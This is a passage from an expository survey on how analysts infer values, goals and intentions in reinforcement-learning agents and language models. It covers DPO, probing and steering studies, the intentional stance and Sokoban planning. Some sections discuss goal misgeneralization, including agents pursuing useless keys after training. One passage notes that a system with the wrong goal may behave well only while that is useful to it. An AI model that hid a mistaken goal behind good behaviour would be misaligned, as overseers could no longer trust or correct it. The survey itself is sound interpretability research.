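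where $D$ is the divergence between the two models and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The solution has the same form as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, with the reference model in place of a uniform policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

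The first term is the log-ratio, multiplied by $\beta$. It compares how probable an answer is under the tuned model and under the reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats this term as an implicit reward. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen by a judge and one rejected. Writing $\ell(y)$ for an answer's log-ratio, the loss for a pair is

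$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ell(y_{\text{chosen}}) - \ell(y_{\text{rejected}})\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. $Z(x)$ cancels because both answers have the same prompt. For the same reason, log-ratios for different prompts are not comparable, just as action scores from different states are not.

The log-ratio can be higher for one answer even when the model gives another more often. Suppose the reference model answers a question about dinner with "bread" 60 per cent of the time and "cake" 10 per cent of the time, and the judge prefers cake. After DPO, the figures are 40 and 20 per cent. The log-ratio is +0.69 for cake and −0.41 for bread, so the implicit reward ranks cake above bread, as the judge does, although the model still answers "bread" twice as often.

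The DPO loss gives no special weight to reversing that order. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss starts at 0.693 and falls to 0.640 in this example. It would be 0.608 when the two answers became equally likely, and it would keep falling smoothly after that. Anyone who claims that a DPO model "ranks" answers correctly therefore needs to specify whether the ranking is by log-ratio or by probability.

The chosen answer can even become less likely. If cake fell from 10 to 5 per cent and bread from 60 to 6, cake's log-ratio would be −0.69 and bread's −2.30. The loss would improve, but the model would answer "cake" half as often as before and would mostly give answers the judge never saw.

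Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, its log-ratio is a sum with one term per token. It is tempting to read each term as the reward for that token. For the exact optimum of the penalised objective, however,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $Q$ and $V$ include later penalties as well as the final reward. A token's term is therefore an advantage, and like the lantern's, it can come entirely from what follows. A word such as "However" could have a high log-ratio because it often leads to a correction, even if the judge has no opinion about the word. Real training rarely reaches the exact optimum, so the equation is at best approximate in practice.

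### What a token's rise in rank shows

Analysts can also rank the whole vocabulary at one point in a text under both the reference model and the tuned one, then look for tokens that rank higher in the tuned model. The chance levels for unrelated rankings don't apply, because the tuned model started as the reference model and keeps most of its order. A rise shows that tuning made the token more likely after that text, relative to the tokens it overtook. This is preference in the sense of choice, and it holds only for the texts the analyst tried.

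The number of places a token moves in the ranking means little without the probabilities. A token that rises from 60,000th to 30,000th may have gone from a one-in-a-trillion chance to two in a trillion, so the model will still almost never write it. A token that moves from second to first may have gained only half a percentage point, but if the model always writes the top token, the rest of the text can change. A token can also rise without becoming more likely if tuning made the tokens above it less likely.

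As with the cellar agent, the analyst can use controls such as repeating the tuning with several seeds and tuning further copies on preference data with the chosen and rejected labels shuffled. If "cake" rises just as much after shuffled training, the judge's preference for cake can't be the reason.

### The Value Axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a value estimate inside Qwen3-8B, an open language model. They searched its activations for a direction that would track how likely the model's current approach was to succeed.

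They began with 300 artificial conversations, in which another model, Claude Opus 4.6, played the part of Qwen. The player had to rewrite paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and received only +1 or −1 after each attempt. At some point it discovered the rule. The researchers then took the next paragraph it wrote, and subtracted the average activations before the dash from the average activations after it:

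$$\mathbf{v} = \text{mean}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{after}}) - \text{mean}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{before}})$$

The idea is that success is assured once the dash is written. On 25 new rules, the direction separated tokens before the deciding one from those after it almost perfectly, scoring above 0.95, where guessing would score 0.5. However, tokens after the dash also come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked position could pass this test too.

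Position can't explain the results of the tests on code, which compared correct programs with damaged versions. Correct programs mostly scored higher on the axis. But shortening variable names shifted the score more than real bugs did, even though a program with one-letter names should still work. So the axis seems to reflect partly whether code looks normal.

Jiang and colleagues also list the 30 tokens whose scores the direction raises most, and note that many express encouragement, such as "go further" and "bonus points". The top two are Chinese phrases for "other problems" and "omission". A list of 30 tokens leaves a lot of room to pick examples that fit an interpretation.

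The steering experiments provide stronger evidence. The researchers added the direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it from them, while the model worked. On competition maths problems, adding it made the model more likely to say that its answer would be correct and less likely to backtrack with phrases such as "Wait". It also made the model less likely to say yes when asked whether its answer would be incorrect, so the direction doesn't simply make the model say yes. On programming problems, adding it produced shorter code with fewer comments, while subtracting it produced long, rambling comments. The direction therefore affects how confidently the model behaves, though it may also represent other things.

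Next, the researchers tested whether preference training changes this estimate. They used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick one particular word, such as "accordion", from lists of four or five words. The copies picked their word 27 per cent of the time before training and 88 per cent afterwards. The researchers then placed each option in the model's reply and measured its score on the axis. The trained word had the highest score in 21 per cent of trials before training and 36.2 per cent afterwards.

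The rise is fairly consistent, with 44 of the 50 words moving up, but it is much smaller than the change in behaviour. The models picked the trained word in almost nine trials out of ten, but another word scored highest on the axis in nearly two thirds of trials, so an analyst who used the axis to predict the models' choices would usually be wrong.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether raising an option's score in the user's list made the model more likely to pick that option, as it should if the axis measures liking. They found no such increase in the original model with ten words. The model picked the word about 38 per cent of the time without steering, and less often with strong steering in either direction. Training had also left the words' scores in the user's text almost unchanged, at 19.3 per cent before and 20.2 per cent after for the ten copies they checked.

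They conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course, not how desirable the word is. In the terms used for the cellar agent, the axis is closer to a forecast than to a goal. A second direction, which the researchers built by comparing paragraphs written before and after the first positive feedback, supports this reading. Adding it to the option in the user's text raised the selection rate from 37.7 to 44.1 per cent. Steering the user's text can therefore influence the choice, so the value axis's failure to do so is evidence about the axis itself.

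After training, the preferred word is also more probable in the model's own reply, so its higher score could reflect that probability instead. Comparing equally probable words would help separate the two explanations. The experiments on preference training also used only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

Outside such experiments, the axis is easy to overinterpret. On real user prompts, the tuned model's scores were low for political questions such as whether Taiwan is part of China. This doesn't establish that the model dislikes politics, because a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake* was also among the lowest-scoring prompts. The highest scores went to requests to extract specific facts from a passage, where it is clear what counts as success. The reference model, which had not been post-trained, showed no such pattern, so the comparison shows that post-training produced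 it.

### When a model acts against its own estimates

A model's choice can also conflict with information it appears to have. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using gpt-oss-20b, an open model, in a small text-based maze. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and could reason in writing before each move.

They estimated two things separately. Probes on the model's activations gave a probability for each possible situation, which they treat as the model's belief $\hat q$. They then fitted a value $g$ to each situation so that the values would predict the model's moves as well as possible. The belief-action gap is the value the model gives up by making its actual move $a$ instead of the best move under that belief:

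$$\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\left[g(\text{next}(s,a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\left[g(\text{next}(s,a))\right]$$

Suppose the probes indicate an 80 per cent probability that the model is in one corridor and a 20 per cent probability that it is in another. Going up has a value of 3 in the first corridor and 0 in the second, while going left has a value of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The expected values are 2.4 for up and 1.2 for left, so a model that goes left has a gap of 1.2.

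Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. After reasoning, the model's moves were more consistent with the beliefs estimated by the probes, even though those estimates were less certain. The comparison is unreliable, though, because values were fitted separately for each condition. The values for immediate answers predicted only 29.2 per cent of moves in situations held out from fitting, where guessing among four directions would get 25 per cent. The values after reasoning predicted 45.2 per cent. A gap calculated from such values may reflect poor estimates as much as inconsistent behaviour.

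In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly reported, in answer to a direct question, that a wall blocked a direction, but moved that way anyway. Its choices also often changed when its reports did not. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points, forced a choice and recorded the scores of the four moves. The top-scoring move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. Of 682 such changes, only 14 came with a change in whether one of the model's reports about its situation was correct. An analyst who read the scores at one arbitrary point could easily have recorded a preference that changed a few sentences later.

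The researchers also tested what controls the model's choice. When they added a sentence asserting that the second-ranked move was correct, that move always rose to first place if the eventual choice had a probability below 70 per cent at that point. If the probability was 95 per cent or more, the second-ranked move rose to first place 62.5 per cent of the time. A probe could tell how decided the model was from its activations over the last few tokens of reasoning, but editing those activations gave little control over which move it chose. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same as a random direction of equal size. Other edits might work better.

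Okcu and colleagues caution that they use "belief", "preference" and "value" as names for measurements, and that these are not evidence of intentionality.

### Separating preferences from imperfect decisions

Fitting values to moves treats every mistake as a clue to what the model wants. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to avoid this by estimating preferences and decision-making flaws together. Their models played three games with a scripted partner, in which they could contribute to a common fund, help prevent a shared loss or draw on a limited resource. If $X$ is the model's own earnings, $Y$ the partner's and $E$ the effect on the environment, the utility of an outcome is proportional to

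$$\theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\right] - \theta_{eq}\,|X - Y| + \theta_{env}\,E$$

The four weights represent preferences for money, altruism, equality and the environment. Five more parameters describe how the model may fall short of maximising this utility. It can discount the future, look only one step ahead, choose inconsistently between options of similar value, repeat its last move or pick at random. A model that contributes little might have a low weight for altruism, or it might fail to look beyond the current round. The fitting procedure tests both explanations against all the observed choices.

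The researchers also gave the same models 15 tests of economic preferences, such as choosing how to divide money. Ten were established, and the researchers designed the other five. Without instructions about what to value, all three models appeared generous on these tests, giving their own and their partner's earnings about equal weight. In the games, the estimated weight on the partner's earnings was close to zero. The difference persisted in the final round, when there was no future to plan for, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation. Conclusions about a language model's preferences can therefore depend on whether the evidence comes from questionnaires or games.

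Preferences fitted to one game partly carried over to others. Using all the parameters from one game without refitting, the method generally predicted choices in another at least as accurately as did the assumption that the model perfectly pursued the priorities in its instructions. But there were large exceptions. When models were told to care only about the environment, their estimated environmental weight averaged 0.985 in the game about preventing a shared loss and 0.423 in the game about the limited resource. Either the models' priorities shifted with the game, or their play in the second game had a flaw that the five parameters don't cover.

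Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting both parts together doesn't establish a unique way to separate them, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. They get an answer by restricting the possible planners. For example, they assume that a model never systematically favours the options it values least, which excludes the planner that does as badly as it can. Their starting assumptions also favour long-sighted, consistent choices unless the data indicate otherwise. These assumptions are reasonable for a competent model, but the researchers chose them, and the estimated preferences depend on them.

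## What it takes to infer an intention or understanding

Abels and colleagues had to assume what kind of decision-maker a language model was before they could estimate its preferences. Claiming that an agent intends something likewise requires an assumption about what counts as an intention, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about that.

### What counts as having a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour well. He calls this the intentional stance: we treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and work out what such an agent would do. In the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from the laws of physics and its construction. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of his examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola,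 while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the room near the set temperature" and "switch on the heating below the set temperature" are about equally simple. For a network that plays Go, a mechanical description is mostly a vast list of weights, while "it wants to win" is only four words long and predicts a good deal of what the network does.

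Dennett's view has the advantage of applying the same standard to networks as to people. We conclude that a colleague wants coffee without inspecting her neurons, so anyone who demands more evidence for a network has to explain why.

A second view is that a goal has to be among the causes of what the agent does, because a goal can predict behaviour well in every situation tested and still play no part in producing it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe two ways behaviour can mislead. An agent that keeps failing may lack the skill rather than the goal, and a system with the wrong goal may behave well for as long as that is useful to it.

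Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn this idea into a definition. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

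The cellar agent's expected return is 7.3 if it takes the lantern and 5.3 if it walks past. If walking past also guaranteed it the lantern, walking past would be at least as good as taking it, so by this definition the agent intends to get the lantern. Only the door brings reward, but Ward and colleagues deliberately count means as intended. If the lantern also creaks, guaranteeing a creak when the agent walks past would leave that return at 5.3, so the creak is a side effect. Saying that the agent intends to get X is therefore a weaker claim than saying that X is its ultimate goal.

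The definition depends on the agent's own model of the world and its own utilities, which no network outputs. Ward and colleagues also give a version based only on how behaviour changes when the situation does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent adapts perfectly to every such change (is "robustly optimal") and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. Trained agents often don't meet these conditions. Suppose the analyst gives the cellar agent a lit lantern at the start, and it still walks to the hook where the lantern used to hang. Under the behavioural version, having light was not its reason for going there. But perhaps it was, and the agent failed to adapt to a situation that never came up in training.

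Other researchers would rather not apply words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" to AI systems at all, and Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan's warning against doing so. The best argument for caution is that we infer further behaviour from these words. If a person wants a lantern, we expect her to look for it when it is missing, to accept a torch instead, and to give up if the price is too high. A network that takes the lantern 90 per cent of the time may do none of these things. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) warn that explaining an opaque agent by what a human would do may be inaccurate and risks self-deception and harm. They cite Heider and Simmel's 1944 experiment, in which people who watched a film of moving triangles and a circle described the shapes as characters with motives.

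Testing the inferences that the word would justify is a more useful response to the warning than reporting only the measured behaviour. Reporting only the behaviour is more cautious, but readers usually want to know what the agent will do in a different cellar, and they can't predict that just from knowing that it took the lantern in 90 per cent of these states.

### The agents-and-devices test

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's question into a calculation. They compare two explanations of an observed path $\tau$. An "agent" acts to reach some goal, and a "device" follows fixed reactions to what is in front of it. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

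$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

In the grid world, the agent's possible goals are four coloured balloons. For each goal, the agent takes a best action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and another action otherwise. The calculation averages over all values of $\epsilon$ and all four goals. A device reacts to its last move and the kind of cell it is facing, which together give 24 situations. For the device, the calculation averages over every way of reacting to those situations.

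Suppose a path takes 20 steps and each step is the only best move towards one balloon. Averaging $(1-\epsilon)^{20}$ over all values of $\epsilon$ gives 1/21, and multiplying by the one in four chance of having picked that balloon gives the path a probability of 1/84 under the agent explanation. Suppose also that the path includes four of the device's situations, five times each, with the same reaction each time a situation recurs. Each situation then contributes a factor of 1/56, so the path has a probability of about one in ten million under the device explanation. The agent explanation fits the path far better because one goal accounts for all 20 moves, while the device needs a separate reaction for each situation.

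A path that ran in circles for 25 steps favoured the device by more than 200 million to one. A path that turned whenever it met a wall also favoured the device, although an observer might say that it "wants to avoid walls". A path that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still favoured the agent by about 100,000 to one, so behaviour doesn't have to be efficient to favour the agent.

Whether a path is attributed to a device or an agent depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. One path headed for a balloon and then turned towards another. Its negative log-probability, which is lower for a better explanation, was 64.5 for a device and 92.1 for an agent with one fixed goal. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to switch goals, the figure for an agent fell to 30.3, so the classification changed from clearly a device to clearly an agent. They accept this dependence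 and describe the result as a subjective probability that includes the observer's background knowledge.

Langosco and colleagues build their definition of goal misgeneralization on this test. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new situation and the agent explanation still fits its paths better than the device explanation. They tried the definition on four kinds of path in a grid world, with every accessible square as a possible goal:

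| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck after starting somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the path to the wrong place, the difference is 15.9, so the odds in favour of an agent are $e^{15.9}$, or about 8 million, to one. For the path that gets stuck, the difference is about 3 in favour of the device. With these rounded figures, the probability of an agent is $1/(1+e^{3})$, or 0.047, and rounding can account for the gap between this and the reported 0.0674.

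Neither explanation of the stuck path did noticeably better than guessing, and the agent explanation did slightly worse. The path was mostly random moves, up to 50 of them, and guessing 50 moves from four equally likely options gives a negative log-probability of 69.3. The low probability therefore doesn't mean that the device explanation was good.

Langosco and colleagues scripted all four paths rather than taking them from a trained network, and the path to the wrong place was the shortest route to a fixed square. The table therefore shows that the formula can distinguish a shortest route from aimless wandering, but not that the agents in CoinRun or the mazes would score 0.9999.

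Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible priors over goals are generally hard to choose, and that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments. They also find the division into agents and devices restrictive, since some systems, such as a group of agents, fit neither category well. The devices in these tests were also very simple. A trained network can react to the whole screen, and a richer set of devices might explain a path to the wrong place much better. Even then, the result would show only how best to describe the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues state that even a purely reactive network can lead an observer to take the intentional stance.

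### A numerical criterion for intention

Intention-aware policy graphs also use only observed behaviour, but they produce an intention value for each situation. The analyst describes situations with simple statements, such as "holding the lantern" or "next to the door". She then watches the agent and counts how often each situation leads to each action and each next situation, which gives a graph of probabilities. Next, she proposes desires the agent might have. The intention value for a desire is essentially the probability, according to the graph, that the agent will fulfil it from its present situation. If this value exceeds a commitment threshold, the analyst attributes the intention to the agent.

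Suppose the cellar agent stands beside the lantern and has a 0.9 probability of taking it. The agent counts as intending to take the lantern if the threshold is 0.8, but not if it is 0.95. According to Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, a higher threshold makes the attributions more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained. Researchers can use the method to answer questions such as why the agent took an action, without access to the network or the reward.

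This explicit criterion differs from Ward's in how it treats side effects. If there is a mat in front of the cellar door, the agent will almost certainly step on it, so a proposed desire to step on the mat would get an intention value close to 1. Under Ward's definition, stepping on the mat would be a side effect if the agent could leave just as well without touching it. An analyst using the policy graph can't distinguish an intention from a side effect here without observing the agent in a cellar where the mat lies elsewhere. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues concede that attributing intentions this way may not be completely right formally, but defend it as practical.

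### Separating what went together, and charging for it

Moving the mat is one example of a more general test, in which two things that always went together in training are separated to see which one the agent follows. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so colour clearly had more influence than shape. This could mean that the agent pursues yellow things, or that its network barely distinguishes the two shapes, in which case it was never choosing between colour and shape.

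A more demanding test is whether the agent pursues something even when doing so delays its reward. In another of their mazes, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The extra keys were useless and fetching them delayed the reward, so reward in the new mazes can't explain the behaviour, though a habit that training rewarded still could.

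Varying the length of the detour gives more information. Suppose the cellar is brightly lit, so the lantern no longer helps, and the door is three steps away. Going straight there is worth 7.3. If fetching the lantern adds two steps, leaving is worth 5.9, a loss of 1.4. If it adds four steps, the loss is 2.5. An agent that makes the shorter detour but never the longer one behaves as if the lantern itself were worth between 1.4 and 2.5.

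An agent might stop fetching the lantern beyond some distance because it weighs whether the lantern is worth the walk, or because it reacts to any bright object nearby. To tell which, the analyst can put a wall beside the lantern that lengthens the walk without changing the straight-line distance. An agent that weighs the walk should respond to its added length.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent, from experiments by Langosco and colleagues, that had always found its cheese in the top-right corner region. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between cheese placed elsewhere and the old corner, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps,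 which suggests that the agent wasn't simply comparing the lengths of the two walks. They conclude that the agent pursues several goals depending on context, and that seeing cheese nearby activates one of them.

Language models can also move towards useless objects. Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b, the model from the belief-action study, navigate small grids described in text. When the model needed a key to open a door, it reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. A third grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

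The 17 per cent is the better evidence, because in the two-route grid the model gave up nothing by taking the key and may have favoured the route with the key anyway. It succeeded there in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key and 75.5 per cent without it, a difference that chance could easily produce in about 100 runs of each kind. The prompt also explained what keys do, which the model may have taken as a hint.

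### Changing what the network represents

Tests of behaviour don't show what inside the network produces a choice. Mini and colleagues looked for the part that handles the cheese. The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. They inspected the channels by eye and found 11 whose activations followed the cheese.

They then replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most probable action at the decision point changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11 per cent, which serves as a control for how much the replacement disturbs the agent for other reasons. So these channels influence the agent mainly through the position of the cheese.

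Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze, but the control was only partial. In small mazes without cheese, the average probability per step of following the direct path to a chosen square was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. At 0.65 per step, the agent would have about a 1 per cent chance of walking ten steps without deviating, although it could deviate and still arrive. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

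Some edits worked in only one direction. Subtracting the change that cheese causes in the agent's activations greatly reduced cheese-seeking, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar "top-right" vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal. The edits show that information about the cheese's position helps cause the agent's moves, but they don't show whether the network represents the cheese as something to pursue or merely reacts to it. A thermostat also behaves differently if someone alters its thermometer reading. Mini and colleagues themselves report that subtracting the cheese direction often has the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving the cheese.

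### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Evidence of planning would better support inferring an intention, because a plan connects a present action to a later outcome. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent has no built-in model of the game. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

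The researchers trained probes on the agent's activations at each square to predict whether it would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own movements. Both kinds did far better than probes given only the board. The predictions from the agent's activations usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, these routes became more accurate, as we would expect if it was using the time to improve a plan.

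To test whether the plans affect behaviour, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probes' directions to its activations so as to mark the short route as unused and the first square of the long one as used. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route, with edits from randomly initialised probes as a control:

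| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random probes | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

This is good evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. Without the random edits, we might credit the probes with the roughly 30 per cent of cases in which almost any disturbance was enough. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which a route appears, turns out to be blocked or too inefficient, and another replaces it.

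*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how such a network builds its plans. Some channels store the direction a box will move from each square. The connections between these channels encode how each move changes a position, and they extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that stop a route from continuing.

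These results support a specific claim of understanding, that the network represents part of how moves change the positions of boxes and uses this to choose its actions. Bush and colleagues also found plans in levels with extra boxes and targets, so the network wasn't just repeating memorised solutions. But nobody has shown that it understands Sokoban in any broader sense. The targets also act as endpoints for its plans, which is close to what a causal account requires of a goal, although these experiments didn't separate the targets from anything else that was correlated with reward.

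Judging a network by its behaviour alone can be misleading. In an earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network had a plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the network sometimes paces in cycles at the start of a level, which gives it extra time to compute. The agents-and-devices test classed running in circles as the behaviour of a device, but this network's circling was part of working out a plan.

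### Attribution maps and the people who read them

Bush and colleagues avoided attribution maps, such as those Greydanus and colleagues made for Atari agents, because conclusions from them can depend on subjective interpretation. They cite Atrey, Clary and Jensen, who reviewed how researchers use these maps in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020) and found that many of the resulting claims were subjective or unfalsifiable. Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims by altering Atari games. In Breakout, the maps highlight the tunnel through the bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim for tunnels. If it has, the highlighting should move with the tunnel when the wall is mirrored. It didn't reliably do so, and seemed to depend heavily on location. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing them this way.

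People also differ in how much they learn from displayed values. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson and colleagues showed 124 non-experts an agent playing a simple strategy game. Participants saw attribution maps, bars showing the agent's predicted rewards of each type, both, or neither. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. The 2022 study that combined HIGHLIGHTS clips with reward decomposition found that the decomposed values were generally more useful for identifying an agent's priorities, while the clips helped further when two agents' priorities were similar. Both studies measured how well people understood an agent, but neither directly tested how often people mistake a forecast of reward for a goal.

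### What "the agent has learned to value X" can mean

An analyst who writes this sentence could mean any of the following. The claims aren't strictly ordered from weaker to stronger, since an agent could plan to get X only as a means to something else, or give up other things for X without any plan.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Training raised X's score | The same rise in several separately trained agents, beyond what chance produces |
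| The agent tends to choose X | Choices in states where X and the alternatives are all available, stable across late checkpoints |
| The agent predicts more reward with X | Critic values for states that differ only in X, checked against the returns the agent then gets |
| The agent uses X as a means | It stops going for X when it gets the same benefit some other way |
| The agent pursues X even when X no longer helps | Costly detours for X after X and reward come apart, at varying prices, with checks for habit and for whether the agent detects the alternatives |
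| A representation of X guides the agent | Edits to that representation redirect behaviour more than random edits of equal size |
| The agent plans to get X | A plan that predicts later actions, changes when a route is blocked, and alters behaviour when edited |

The lantern's rise from ninth place to second in one agent doesn't yet establish even the claim about training. The Sokoban results required probes, edits and controls, and they support a claim about planning for only one kind of agent in one game.

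The table leaves out the claim "the agent wants X", in the everyday sense, because philosophers disagree about what would establish it. A follower of Dennett could accept the claim once the goal of getting X predicted the agent's choices in new situations better than simpler rules did. Someone who requires a want to play a causal role would also need evidence from inside the network. A sceptic could accept every result in the table and still prefer to report the results without the word "wants".
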